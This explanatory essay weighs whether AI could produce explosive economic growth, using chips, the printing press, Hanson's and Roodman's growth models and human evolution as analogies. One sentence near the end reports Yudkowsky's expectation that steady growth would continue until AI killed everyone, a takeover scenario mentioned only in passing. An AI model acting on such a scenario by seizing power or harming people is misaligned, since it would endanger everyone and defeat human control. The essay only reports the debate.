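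Yudkowsky's thought experiment considers the extreme case, in which the engineers are programs running on the chips they design. Each time the chips double in power, the engineers think twice as fast. If every doubling takes them two years of thinking, the first takes two calendar years, the second takes one and the third takes six months, so the infinite series of doublings ends within four years.

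Bloom and colleagues' estimates can be used to account for the growing difficulty of the work. Each time a technology doubles, the research needed to double it again rises by a factor of 2^β. The table assumes a fixed number of designers whose speed doubles with each generation of chips.

| How much harder each doubling is than the last | First doubling | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% harder (β = 0.2, as for chips) | 2 years | 14 months | 8 months |
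| Twice as hard (β = 1, Kurzweil's suggestion) | 2 years | 2 years | 2 years |
| 10.6 times as hard (β = 3.4, as for the whole economy) | 2 years | 10.6 years | 56 years |

The rising difficulty hardly matters with the returns that chips had, and the series still ends in less than five years. Progress nearly stops after the first doubling if the returns are instead those of the whole economy. Kurzweil's steady Moore's law requires a β of exactly 1, but the evidence from chips points to a value far from 1. Yudkowsky similarly observes that Intel's spending on research and factories grew exponentially, but more slowly than the power of its chips. If spending had needed to grow as fast as the chips' power did, Intel would now need hundreds of millions of employees.

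The thought experiment is weaker as a forecast, because making a chip also requires building the factory, running the machines and testing the result. If these steps take one of the two years needed for a doubling, and faster thinking cannot shorten them, a doubling still takes at least a year and Moore's law runs at most twice as fast. Yudkowsky accepts that faster designers would also need faster tools and instruments, and expects the designers to look for ways around such delays.

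A denser chip also does not necessarily make its designers think faster. The speed at which processors run sequential steps stopped following its old trend in 2004, while the number of transistors kept doubling. Since then, programs have gained most from splitting work into parts that run at the same time. Some research can be split this way, but experiments cannot run at the same time if the design of one depends on the result of another.

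### Whether AI would meet the same limit

Research on chips had very high returns, but chips had a modest effect on output because they did a small share of the economy's work. The chip industry is therefore a reasonable guide to how fast AI might improve, particularly if AI does much of the research. The effect on growth depends on how much of the economy's work AI can do, and people who expect rapid growth think AI differs from computers in this respect.

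Computers did a narrow set of tasks, such as storing records, sending messages and doing arithmetic, and a person had to specify each step in advance. Jones notes that a computer can invert a matrix very quickly, but a human still has to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. AI is already taking over some of that work. Jones (2025), in *AI and Economic Growth*, recalls giving OpenAI's o1 Pro model a problem in growth theory that had taken an hour or two at the whiteboard that morning. The model produced the right answer, with five pages of equations, in five minutes. Computing's share of national income never rose much above 4%, whereas wages make up nearly two-thirds, so a technology that keeps moving into new kinds of human work has far more room to raise output.

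Jones and Tonetti's history of automation gives this objection some support. They estimate that if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but kept improving the machines they already used, at least 87% of the growth in total factor productivity since then would not have happened. This suggests that better machines raise growth mainly when they spread to more tasks. The estimate relies on ChatGPT's judgement of which tasks were automated in each decade, and it is sensitive to errors. If the true rate of automation was half their estimate, machines may have improved at their tasks hardly any faster than people did at theirs.

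The share of income going to computers also suggests that uses matter as much as prices. With an elasticity of 0.3 and a fixed set of uses, the fall in IT prices between 1995 and 1999 should have cut that share by about 30%, but it rose. Firms were finding new uses for computers, or at least buying computers in the hope of finding them, faster than prices were falling. After 2000, prices fell faster than new uses spread, so the share fell. For AI to avoid the limit that computers reached, its uses would have to keep spreading for much longer than they did for computers.

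The main disagreement is over how quickly they will spread. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces the gap between the two groups' forecasts largely to economists' belief in weak links. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor finds much of Jones's reasoning sensible but expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, against 13% in Jones's fastest scenario, because automation may come earlier than Jones allows. Growth does explode in Jones and Tonetti's simulations, but only once machines have taken over the last weak links. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes another recent model in which growth can explode even while bottlenecks remain, if automation advances fast enough.

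The weak-links formula implies that for output to double in four years from automation alone, AI would have to make between 38% and 80% of the economy's work nearly free in that time. Since 1950, American businesses have automated about 1.7% of their remaining human tasks each year, or less than 7% over four years. The comparison is rough because these percentages count tasks and not their cost, but the gap is very large.

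Automating cognitive work alone would probably not close it. Jones and Tonetti estimate that cognitive work makes up only a third of the economy, so AI would also need robots that can do a good part of the physical work. Even then, land and natural resources would remain scarce, as Conversable Economist points out. Self-driving cars show how long the last part of a physical task can take to automate. Driverless cars completed a desert race organised by the US military's research agency in 2005, but more than twenty years later people still do most of the driving.

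Jones has spent much of his career studying the steady 2% growth rate, but now treats its continuation as the worst case for AI. He expects AI to change the economy much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020, with most of the change taking decades.

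## The printing press: cheaper knowledge and little trace in national output

People often use language models to find out what others already know, and the printing press served the same purpose. Historians rank it among the greatest inventions. Fernand Braudel listed it with artillery and navigation as one of the three great technological revolutions between 1400 and 1800. But economists have found no clear effect on productivity or income per person. *Information Technology and Economic Change* (Dittmar 2011) compares this to the years before the mid-1990s, when computers seemed to have no effect on productivity.

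The printing press may have left little trace in national output simply because books were a tiny part of the economy. Their real price fell by two-thirds between 1450 and 1500. If households had been spending 0.5% of their income on books, they could then have bought the same books for 0.17%, a saving of a third of one per cent of income that built up over fifty years. The economic historian Gregory Clark accordingly called the effect on the whole economy "unmeasurably small". But this counts only the saving on books, and electric motors likewise did much more for factories than save coal. A merchant who learned to calculate interest from a printed textbook may have gained far more than the price of the book.

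### Cities with and without a press

Income figures for the period are too sparse to show such gains, so Dittmar looked at the populations of cities. Deaths outnumbered births in the cities of the time, so a city grew only if it attracted migrants, who went where they could expect good wages and opportunities. Library catalogues and histories of printing show that printers had set up presses in 205 European cities by 1500, about one in nine.

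Between 1500 and 1600, cities with a press grew about 20 percentage points more than cities without one. This comparison could mislead because printers preferred large cities, which usually grew slowly. Dittmar therefore compared cities of similar size, controlling for ports, navigable rivers, universities, capitals and local institutions. Dittmar also used difference-in-differences to test whether the gap in growth between the two groups changed after printing arrived, using 202 cities with known populations for every century from 1300 to 1800. The 83 cities that adopted printing early had no clear growth advantage between 1400 and 1500 but a large one in the following century. After 1600 the advantage was smaller and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

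Printers might still have picked cities that were about to boom, so Dittmar used distance from Mainz, where Johannes Gutenberg set up the first press around 1450. The method of casting metal type was a trade secret, and most early printers had trained in Mainz or learned from someone who had. A city near Mainz was therefore more likely to get a press, whatever its prospects. If distance affected growth only through printing, it can serve as what economists call an instrument, meaning that the differences in adoption it predicts can be used to estimate the effect of the press.

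| Method | Cities | Population in 1600, compared with a similar city without a press |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison of similar cities | 495 | 21% larger |
| Difference-in-differences | 202 | 40% larger |
| Distance from Mainz as an instrument | 410 | 78% larger |

The 60% figure often quoted from this research has appeared with two meanings. In the abstract of the journal article, Dittmar writes that cities with a press "grew 60% faster" than similar ones. In a summary of the earlier working paper, Dittmar reports an advantage of 60 percentage points, estimated from distance to Mainz. The average city grew by about 30% over the century, so a city with a press would have grown by 48% under the first meaning and 90% under the second. The second is probably the intended one, since it matches a particular estimate, which became 78 points in the published article. The range in that article's conclusion,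 20 to 78 percentage points, is safer to quote, and even the top of it amounts to less than 0.6 percentage points a year.

The lower estimates are also better supported. The margin of error around the 78% runs from about 1% to over 200%. As a check, Dittmar repeated the calculation using distance from Amsterdam, London, Paris, Venice and Wittenberg instead of Mainz, and none gave a significant result. The Paris version implies that a press would have caused a city to lose nearly all its inhabitants. Figures like this arise when distance from a place barely predicts where printers settled, so they are some evidence that distance from Mainz was an unusually good predictor, but they do not show that it affected growth only through printing.

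Zhao (2023), in *Rethinking "Distance From"*, doubts the whole approach. Neighbouring cities are alike in many ways, so distance from almost any point can appear to explain where an idea took hold. In Zhao's simulations, this often happens even when the idea spread from several centres or from none. Most of Zhao's historical evidence concerns Martin Luther's writings and Wittenberg, but Zhao makes the same argument about printing and Mainz. The University of Oxford's *Beyond Mainz* also describes early editions, perhaps printed in Utrecht, that are hard to connect with Mainz.

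### Why the gains stayed local

Nearly all of the advantage came from ports. Port cities with a press had about four times the population in 1600 that they would have had without one, although only 16 ports in the sample had a press. Elsewhere the advantage was about 10% and could have been due to chance. Dittmar attributes the difference to printed books teaching skills that were worth most to merchants in long-distance trade. The first known printed mathematics book, published in Treviso in 1478, was for young people going into commerce. Over the next seventy years, printers issued hundreds of manuals on exchange rates, profit shares and bookkeeping.

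A printing press mainly helped the city it stood in, partly because books were hard to transport. They were heavy, and damp ruined them. Sending 21 books from Lyon to Medina del Campo in Spain cost as much as a skilled craftsman earned in thirty days. If readers in Strasbourg wanted a work from Wittenberg, a Strasbourg printer would usually reprint it. Secrecy about how to cast type also kept other cities from catching up, since the first known published instructions date from 1540. Cities with presses benefited, too, because scholars, merchants and mechanics met in the workshops.

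Few of these obstacles apply to AI. A company can offer a new model in most countries on the same day, and sending an answer abroad costs almost nothing. If AI has effects like those of printing, they should be less concentrated in particular cities and easier to see in national figures.

Some cities can grow faster without the whole economy growing faster. Suppose a press draws 2,000 people from one port to another. Comparing the two ports would show a large effect even if the migrants produce no more than they did before. Dittmar calculates that printing accounted for between 18% and 68% of the growth of European cities in the sixteenth century, but this assumes that presses did not slow growth in cities without them.

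Migration from the countryside could raise total output, though probably not by much. If printing led 2% of the population to move to cities, and each migrant then produced 50% more, output would rise by 1%, or 0.01% a year over a century. Printing could therefore have had a large effect on cities without visibly affecting the whole economy.

Some of the largest effects of printing were religious and political. *Printing and Protestants* (Rubin 2012), which also relies on distance from Mainz, finds that cities with a press by 1500 were 52 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1530. Religious wars followed, and during the Thirty Years War (1618–48) the output of German presses fell by about 80% and some regions lost nearly a third of their people. Dittmar suggests that these conflicts may have offset the economic benefits of printing. A forecaster who uses the press as a model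 for AI should therefore allow for the possibility that AI's political effects will be larger than its effect on output, and may reduce that effect.

### A return that took centuries

Printing could also have raised growth by making research easier, which is why it counts as an invention in the method of invention. Scholars could compare texts once held in different libraries and find errors in them. More people could take part as printers moved away from Latin. Binzel, Link and Ramachandran, in *Language, Knowledge, and Growth*, find that the share of titles in everyday spoken languages rose from around 30% in 1500 to almost 60% in 1600.

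This research took a very long time to produce an economic return. The first scientific journals appeared in 1665, two centuries after Gutenberg, and sustained growth in income per person began more than a century after that. One reason may be that the press hardly improved. Printing technology was much the same in 1800 as in 1500, and book prices fell far more slowly after 1500 than in the first fifty years of printing. Without further improvement, the press could raise the pace of discovery only once. AI is improving much faster than the press ever did. The press also did little to spread industrial techniques, which still spread largely through skilled workers moving from place to place.

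The printing press's contribution to modern growth depends on what would have happened without it. If the press brought the start of modern growth forward by fifty years, and income per person then grew by 1% a year, people at any later date were about 64% richer because of it. That would make the press far more valuable than any estimate based on book prices suggests. If science would have developed just as soon through handwritten letters and manuscripts, the gain was zero. If science could never have developed without print, almost all modern growth depended on print. But that growth would equally have depended on universities, instruments and anything else science required, so it could not be attributed to the press alone.

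East Asia offers a partial test, because printers there had movable type long before Gutenberg. Bi Sheng made type from baked clay in China in the 1040s, and a Korean book printed with metal type in 1377 still survives. Neither China nor Korea had an industrial revolution of its own in the following centuries, so movable type was not enough to cause one.

But this test is imperfect, because movable type was less practical in China than in Europe. A Chinese printer needed thousands of kinds of type, compared with a few hundred for a European printer. Most Chinese printers instead carved each page into a wooden block, which was cheap and let them print more copies whenever they found buyers. Woodblock printing is therefore a better comparison for Gutenberg's press. Under the Song dynasty (960–1279), woodblocks supported a busy book trade in what was probably the world's most advanced economy.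 Even that did not lead to sustained growth, which suggests that cheap books were not enough either.

Something else about Europe must have mattered, possibly commercial competition. The Korean court controlled much of the country's metal type, whereas European printing was a business that neither guilds nor governments restricted in its first decades. More than 7,000 printing firms operated in over 300 European cities between 1450 and 1600 (Dittmar 2013, *New media, firms, ideas, and growth*). Europe also had many rival states, so an author banned by one ruler could often publish under another. The two regions differed in so many ways that comparing them cannot show which difference was decisive, or whether the press was necessary. But the comparison does give a reason to doubt any forecast that derives growth from the technology alone.

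### Language models as a new kind of print

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, published in *Science*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) make the modern case for comparing AI with printing. They argue that these models let people use information that other people have gathered, as writing, print and libraries do, and that it is a mistake to see them as intelligent agents. For example, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is drawing on the letters of thousands of earlier applicants. Shalizi (2025), a statistician and co-author of the paper, calls language models a new form of information retrieval.

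Models also rearrange what they contain, and Farrell and colleagues compare them with markets in this respect. A price condenses what many buyers and sellers know into one number that anyone can use without understanding how the product is made. A model similarly condenses a huge body of text and can apply it to a new request. They think this view of models implies a larger potential impact, because print, markets and bureaucracies were central to the social transformations of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. They also expect that models could speed up science by finding connections between distant fields.

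The argument's most important claim for growth is that models can only spread and rearrange existing knowledge. If so, the direct gain depends on how much useful knowledge people are failing to use. Suppose every doctor gets instant access to the best known treatments. Patients benefit, but once all doctors have caught up, further progress depends on people finding better treatments. Farrell and colleagues expect this limit because developers train models to reproduce typical patterns in text, which should make the models least accurate when a situation is rare or new. Farrell and Shalizi (2026) repeat the point in *AI as social technology* but set aside scientific uses such as protein folding, which are among the uses that matter most for long-run growth.

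### Proofs that nobody had written

The mathematics of 2026 is hard to reconcile with such a limit. Williams (2026) recounts the year's results in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. In May, an OpenAI model settled a well-known conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points. In September, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow, and in October it released 706 significant results at once. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof, which Alpöge had found with the company's model Claude, is 17 million lines long in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checking programs the next day.

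A press can reproduce only what someone has already written, and nobody had written these proofs. Alpöge contributed a good deal. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that Alpöge steered the search towards a setting where two ideas might work together, and that Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. But *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Alpöge as saying, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

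Defenders of the comparison can answer that the models combined ideas that people had already published. The mathematician Nestor Guillen takes this view of the work on fluids in *Happy, those able to know the causes of things* (2026). He notes that Tristan Buckmaster, who announced a related result a day before OpenAI announced its own, gave considerable credit to the earlier ideas of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Guillen thinks all mathematicians can take pride in a new idea from a model, because it grows out of their shared work.

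This may well be true, but it gives little reason to expect slow growth. Economists commonly describe human invention as recombining ideas too, and Dittmar relies on that account to explain why printing mattered. A system that can combine old ideas well enough to prove the Riemann hypothesis is doing much of what researchers do, even if we call it a cultural technology.

Another reply is that people have gained little from the proof so far. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof should give people insight, which 17 million lines of code do not. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard said soon after the announcement that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Mathematicians had long assumed the theorem was true and had already worked out many of its consequences, so they hoped a proof would bring new methods. Williams reports that it is too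 early to tell whether this one does. Applied research is different, because a patient can benefit from a drug even if nobody understands why it works.

A better reply is that success in mathematics may not carry over to other fields. A model can use Lean to check a proof without any experiment, whereas chemists have to make a compound and doctors have to wait to see whether patients recover. Williams raises the possibility that AI could solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. If so, AI could transform mathematics while experiments still limited the pace of most research.

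Even then, the long delay after Gutenberg would be a doubtful guide to how soon AI might affect growth. Printed books could affect the economy only through people who read them, had ideas of their own and taught others. People are still working through the Riemann proof in much the same way, but an AI system can read another system's results as soon as they appear and start on the next problem.

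## Farming and industry: past changes in the growth rate of the whole economy

Electricity, computer chips and the printing press changed how people lived, but none of them visibly raised the long-run growth rate of the whole economy. A forecaster who looks only at cases like these will probably conclude that AI won't raise it either. Some forecasters therefore look instead at the few times when growth sped up. By rough estimates, the human economy took more than 200,000 years to double before farming and about 900 years after it. The latest doubling took 19 years, from 2000 to 2019.

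In *The impact of artificial intelligence*, Garfinkel (2023) distinguishes general-purpose technologies from revolutionary ones. General-purpose technologies transform economies, armies and politics, but usually very gradually, because many things slow their spread. Revolutionary technologies bring much deeper change. Garfinkel thinks AI could be revolutionary if it eventually replaces human labour in most kinds of work, and that the closest precedents would then be the Neolithic Revolution, when people took up farming, and the Industrial Revolution.

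Farming and industry are in this class because the growth of the whole economy sped up with each. They can suggest how large another acceleration might be, but they cannot show that AI will cause one.

### Hanson's growth modes

The best-known forecast from this class is in Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998). The figures below come from the May 2000 version. Hanson started with DeLong's estimates of world output, which go back to one million BC. For most of that time people lived near subsistence, so these are largely estimates of population. For the period before 10,000 BC, he substituted two newer population figures, of about ten thousand people two million years ago and half a million around 750,000 BC.

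Hanson then treated history as a sequence of growth modes, each with its own constant doubling time. A faster mode starts out as a tiny part of the economy and eventually dominates it. In the simpler of his two models, total output is the sum of the modes. The other model combines an old mode x and a new mode y as

output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

If a is 1, this is the ordinary sum. A higher a makes the change from one mode to the next more sudden, and an a close to zero makes it very gradual. Hanson estimates a at 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming, which competed for the same land and labour. He estimates it at 0.094 for the change from farming to industry, perhaps because the two helped each other. For example, better farming freed workers for factories, and factories made better farm tools.

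| Mode | Doubling time, simple sum | Times faster than the mode before | Doubling time, flexible model | Times faster than the mode before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | | 34 million years | |
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 150 | 224,000 years | 150 |
| Farming | 860 years | 270 | 909 years | 250 |
| Unnamed, from 1730 | 58 years | 15 | | |
| Industry | 15 years | 4 | 6.3 years | 140 |

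The row for animal brains shows how fast the largest brains grew before the human economy existed. The unnamed mode has no obvious historical meaning, but the simple sum seems to require it because industrialisation was too gradual to model as a single step.

To forecast the next mode, Hanson assumed it would be faster than industry by one of the factors in the table. In the flexible model, which he prefers, industry doubles every 6.3 years, or about 329 weeks. Dividing by the three past speed-ups gives doubling times of 1.3, 2.1 and 2.3 weeks. In the simple sum, industry doubles every 15 years, and dividing by the four past speed-ups gives about 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 4 years. If the economy doubled every 4 years, it would grow by 19% a year, which is below the usual threshold for explosive growth. If it doubled every 0.05 years, it would double about twenty times a year and so grow about a millionfold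 annually.

Both models fit the same data almost equally well, with average errors of 1.7% and 1.8%. Their forecasts differ mainly because one treats industrialisation as a single large acceleration and the other as two smaller ones. A forecaster who uses this reference class must therefore still decide how to divide up the last three centuries.

Hanson's forecast also changed as he worked on it. In *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998), an email announcing an early draft, he gave a range of one month to four years. In the abstract of a later version, he is more cautious than in the May 2000 text, writing that the pattern "weakly suggests" a doubling time of days.

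The date of the next transition is harder to forecast than the growth rate that would follow it. If the industrial mode multiplied output by as much as hunting or farming did, the flexible model would put the next transition in 1976 or 1996. Hanson got 2067 or 2075 by counting only the growth of the new mode, and dates as late as 2120 by comparing it with animal brains.

He also tested both models using only data up to 1900. The simple sum predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, close to the actual 37-fold. The flexible model predicted only 22-fold, mostly because it put the full arrival of industry in 2060 instead of 2020.

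The flexible model also does badly on the years since 2000. With Hanson's parameters, its formula implies growth of about 5% a year, enough to multiply output by 2.7 between 2000 and 2019, but output only doubled. An allowance for new and better goods, like the one in DeLong's series, would raise the actual increase only to a factor of about 2.3. The world economy has therefore never reached the 6.3-year doubling time on which the two-week forecast is based, and has not been approaching it.

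The oldest population figures are also weak. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, notes that the estimate of ten thousand people comes from genetics and covers only the ancestors of people now living. Those ancestors may have been a small part of the population at the time. The estimate of half a million seems to contain an arithmetical mistake, since the assumptions about land and density behind it give 9.65 million. Two of the three speed-ups behind the two-week forecast, from brain growth to hunting and from hunting to farming, depend on a hunting mode fitted to these figures.

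### More people, more ideas

A rival reading of the same history has no separate modes. Growth speeds up all the time, because a larger economy supports more people and more people have more ideas. The economist Michael Kremer gave this account its standard form in 1993. Suppose each person has the same small chance of thinking of something useful, such as a better plough, and everyone can then copy it. Technology improves faster when there are more people:

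growth rate of technology = constant × population

While people live near subsistence, better technology leads to a larger population rather than higher incomes. Population therefore grows in proportion to technology, and its growth rate rises with its size, doubling when the population doubles.

Roodman applies a more general version to total output:

growth rate of output = s × output^B

If B is zero, growth is constant. If B is 1, growth is proportional to output, as in Kremer's account. For any B above zero, each doubling takes less time than the last, and output becomes infinite on a definite date, much as in Yudkowsky's thought experiment about chip designers. The time left is

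years to infinity = 1 / (B × current growth rate)

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve of this kind to two thousand years of population estimates. The curve reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. Roodman, writing for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, takes the prediction as tongue in cheek and notes that population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and then fell by half.

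Output has followed the pattern of accelerating growth more closely than population has. Slate Star Codex's *1960* describes the world economy's doubling time as falling throughout human history, along an almost straight line towards the early twenty-first century. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds that the growth rate rose roughly in line with the size of the economy.

Roodman's example for Open Philanthropy shows why technology matters so much to growth. An economy has one unit each of labour, equipment, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation it invests enough to double all four. Doubling labour, equipment and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. With four times as much to invest, the next generation adds four units to each input instead of one. This raises each input from 2 to 6 and output ninefold,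 to 36. By the same rule, output reaches 1,764 a generation later. If technology had stayed at its first level, output would have only doubled each generation.

Roodman fitted the equation to estimates of world output from 10,000 BC to 2019, allowing for random shocks such as plagues. His preferred estimate of B is 0.55, and the median date for infinite output is 2047. Other choices of data within the same series give dates from 2041 to 2060. When he reran history from 10,000 BC with the fitted model, random shocks changed the timing greatly. Growth exploded before 3000 BC in one run and had still not done so by AD 5000 in others.

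Output cannot become infinite. Roodman thinks that when a model predicts it will, the model has left something out, such as the time that inventions take to spread or the limited energy reaching the Earth. In a version where production uses up natural resources, output shoots up and then collapses. He concludes that long-run growth is less stable than the last two centuries suggest and could break sharply upwards or downwards. Korotayev also finds that simple curves describe the long acceleration well, but he thinks change will more likely begin to slow around the date when those curves reach infinity.

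Roodman also found periods that the model predicts poorly. When he fitted it to the data before 1820, it gave only about a 5% chance of output as high as the actual 1820 figure. Output was surprisingly high again in 1870 and 1913, which suggests that the Industrial Revolution was more than a random fluctuation around a smooth trend. Output has been surprisingly low since 1990.

With B at 0.55, the formula for the years to infinity gives a date of 2047 only if output was already growing by about 6.5% a year in 2019, roughly twice the actual rate. Starting from 3% growth, it gives a date around 2080, assuming growth starts accelerating again immediately.

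### Garfinkel's objections

*Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (Garfinkel, 2020) mainly argues that there is hardly any evidence for continuous acceleration. Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BC appear to come from a single speculative paragraph in an older book. Garfinkel fitted the growth equation to the usual population estimates, adding later dates one at a time. B, which is positive if growth accelerates, was not clearly above zero until the data reached about 1750. Giving more weight to longer intervals changed the result, but mainly because of one figure, for the five thousand years after 10,000 BC.

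Fitting the equation to the whole of history can show that growth has risen, but not whether it rose all along. If growth had been zero until 1700 and a steady 2% ever since, the fit would still give a B above zero.

Paul Christiano replied by extrapolating growth rates backwards. If the world economy grew fivefold between AD 1 and 1700, the same rate would imply 13,000-fold growth over the previous ten thousand years. That is far too much, so growth must have sped up at some point before industry. But if the economy only doubled between AD 1 and 1500, the same calculation gives hundredfold growth over the earlier period, which is quite plausible. The case for acceleration between the farming and industrial revolutions therefore depends on how many people were alive in AD 1, and the estimates could easily be wrong by enough to change the conclusion. Christiano provisionally accepted that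 these figures were too poor to use.

He did not accept that this favoured separate revolutions. He argued that discarding bad data removes evidence for both views, and that a single accelerating process is simpler than three modes with their own growth rates and starting dates. Three constant rates also fit the period after 1500 badly, and the data for that period are better. Garfinkel answered that a transition lasting a few centuries need not follow Hanson's formula, and that the arrival of American crops in Europe and Asia makes the period after 1500 unusual.

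A further objection is that growth had different causes in each era. Among hunters, much of it may have come from human evolution. Farming economies grew as people cleared land, spread crops and acquired draught animals. Research and fossil fuels became important only later. China had perhaps thirty times as many people as Britain when industry began, yet it produced few of the key inventions. This would be hard to explain if the number of people having ideas were the main cause of growth. Garfinkel therefore prefers to describe the Industrial Revolution as a phase transition, in which some barrier to growth fell or a new feedback loop began.

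Christiano regards differences of a few centuries between regions as noise that any model of ten thousand years must allow for. Roodman, who also replied, adds that economists count institutions and culture as part of "technology", since they affect how much a society gets from its labour and land. A larger population may also try out more institutions and cultural practices. This broad definition makes the theory harder to refute but less informative, because almost any cause of growth then counts as an idea.

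The most direct evidence against continuous acceleration is recent. Garfinkel thinks the growth rate of world output most likely stopped rising around the mid-twentieth century. Population explains part of this. According to DeLong, population growth rose from 0.2% a year in 1500–1800 to 1.9% in 1950–75, then fell to 1.6% in the next quarter-century. As people became richer they had fewer children, so higher output no longer led to more people to come up with ideas. Christiano agrees that several decades of stagnation make further stagnation more likely.

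The estimated chance of another acceleration also depends on whether one counts in years or in doublings of output, as a commenter in the same exchange pointed out. Since 10,000 BC, world output has doubled about 15 times and growth has had two great accelerations. Counting in years gives a chance of less than 2% per century. Counting in doublings gives about one in eight per doubling, or around 45% per century at 3% growth, since output would then double more than four times in a century. Counting in doublings makes more sense if accelerations come from accumulated ideas and resources, while counting in years would suit a cause such as a change in climate. Neither estimate is very reliable, because both are based on only two events.

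The disagreement is smaller than it seems. Judging from growth history, Christiano says "maybe, maybe not" to another acceleration. Garfinkel accepts that someone who knew only that growth had jumped twice might reasonably give better than even odds of at least one more jump. Roodman notes that Hanson's separate modes lead to forecasts at least as extreme as his own curve. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* still describes continuous acceleration as a reasonable though ambiguous fit to the past. The record is good enough to show that growth rates can change enormously, but too limited to show when they will.

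### Removing the limit set by population

The strongest reason for placing AI in this class is that it could restore the link between output and ideas. At present a richer world cannot quickly produce more researchers, because people take twenty years or more to grow up and train, and many choose to have few children. If AI systems could do research as well as people, a company could spend its revenue on chips and run more copies. For this reason, a reader replying to *1960* expected AI that could do research at a human level to return growth to its old accelerating path.

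Bloom and colleagues found that ideas have been getting harder to find, but Roodman calculates that this alone would not prevent growth from exploding. Adapted to his model, their figures imply that each time technology doubles, a given research budget buys only an eighth as much further improvement. With his illustrative parameters, growth still explodes unless the budget buys less than about one five-hundredth as much. Growth explodes because he lets labour, equipment and skills all grow with output, so research budgets grow faster than research gets harder.

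That result depends on an elasticity of substitution of 1 between inputs, which means that enough of one input can always make up for a shortage of another. With an elasticity of 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti use, weak links would keep the old feedback from fully returning until AI did nearly all the work of research and production. An AI that made human scientists three times as productive would raise growth a lot, but the number of scientists would still limit growth.

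A 2026 argument based on the Industrial Revolution supports a similar conclusion. It builds on a 2025 study of the English economy by Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*. Until 1600, English wages rose only when the population fell, as one would expect if productivity was not growing and everyone depended on the same land. Productivity then grew for two centuries. Around 1800 growth increased sharply, and wages rose more in sixty years than in the previous two hundred.

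The study attributes much of this sharp increase to the economy becoming less dependent on land. Population and equipment were growing fast, which should have made land scarcer and driven up rents. Rents stayed almost flat, so land must have become less important. The most likely reason is coal. A mine takes up far less land than the forests and fields needed to produce the same amount of energy from firewood and animal feed. Fernihough and O'Rourke (2020) found that European cities near coalfields grew faster, but only after 1750.

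A simple model shows how this could raise growth without faster invention. Suppose one input is fixed and all the others grow as fast as output, with an elasticity of 1 between them. Then

long-run growth = productivity growth / fixed input's share of income

If productivity grows by 0.2% a year and land earns 40% of income, the economy grows by 0.5% a year. If land's share falls to 10%, it grows by 2%, with productivity improving no faster than before. (Wages rose after 1800, so population did not fully keep pace with output, and the real effect was smaller.)

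In the argument about AI, human labour takes the place of land. With productivity growth of 1% a year, a fixed number of workers and two-thirds of income going to wages, the formula gives growth of 1.5% a year. If wages fell to 10% of income because machines did most of the work, it gives 10%. Explosive growth of 30% a year would require a wage share of about 3%. The formula does not show how quickly the share could fall, and the economy would need time to build the machines.

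This version of the comparison is useful because it specifies a mechanism that one can look for in the present. But it does not account for the rise in world growth between 1500 and 1800, before coal mattered much. Steam contributed late, and Garfinkel attributes much of the earlier rise to trade and new crops. Coal may better explain why growth continued, when earlier booms had stalled, than why it began.

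Labour may also be harder to replace than land was. Land mostly supplied food, fuel and materials, while people do thousands of different jobs. Labour's share of income has not fallen much so far in the 2020s. Even a service that AI performs without human help depends on people who design chips, build data centres and run power stations. If those people became the scarce input, growth would still depend on how many of them there were, even if AI took over a large part of the economy. Nobody seems to have measured how much of the cost of AI goes to wages across the whole supply chain.

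## Biological evolution: the rapid rise of humans from apes

Farming and industry changed how people lived without changing their brains very much. Forecasters who think AI will change the mind doing the work, as well as the work, look for a precedent in the evolution of humans. The ancestors of people and chimpanzees separated about seven million years ago. Chimpanzees still live in African forests and fish for termites with twigs, while people have been to the Moon. The argument from this case runs as follows:

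1. Human brains have much the same layout as chimpanzee brains and are three to four times as large.
2. The change happened quickly by the standards of evolution.
3. It gave people vastly more power than any other animal has.
4. So a fairly small change to a thinking system can greatly increase what it can do, and the same could happen with AI.

This leads to an unusual growth forecast. In Yudkowsky and Christiano's (2021) online debate, Yudkowsky mainly expected world output to keep growing by about 5% a year until AI killed everyone, with no period of explosive growth first. Someone less worried about what AI would do with its power could accept the same argument and expect a sudden boom instead.

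### Brain growth in the fossil record

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky asks how much extra ability a given amount of natural selection produced. If intelligence had become much harder to improve as it increased, each step should have taken far longer than the last. The fossils show no such slowdown. About 3.2 million years separate the ape-like *Australopithecus* from *Homo erectus*, and 1.8 million separate *Homo erectus* from *Homo sapiens*. Yudkowsky admits that these landmarks are arbitrary, but brain size shows no slowdown either. Typical volumes in the three groups were roughly 450, 850 and 1,350 cubic centimetres, so brains grew by about 125 cubic centimetres per million years in the first period and 280 in the second.

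Brain size was probably not the main improvement. Evolution can enlarge an organ quickly, so if a bigger ape brain had been enough to make a human, the change should have taken much less time. Elephants have about three times as many neurons as people, though most of them are in the cerebellum, which mainly coordinates movement.

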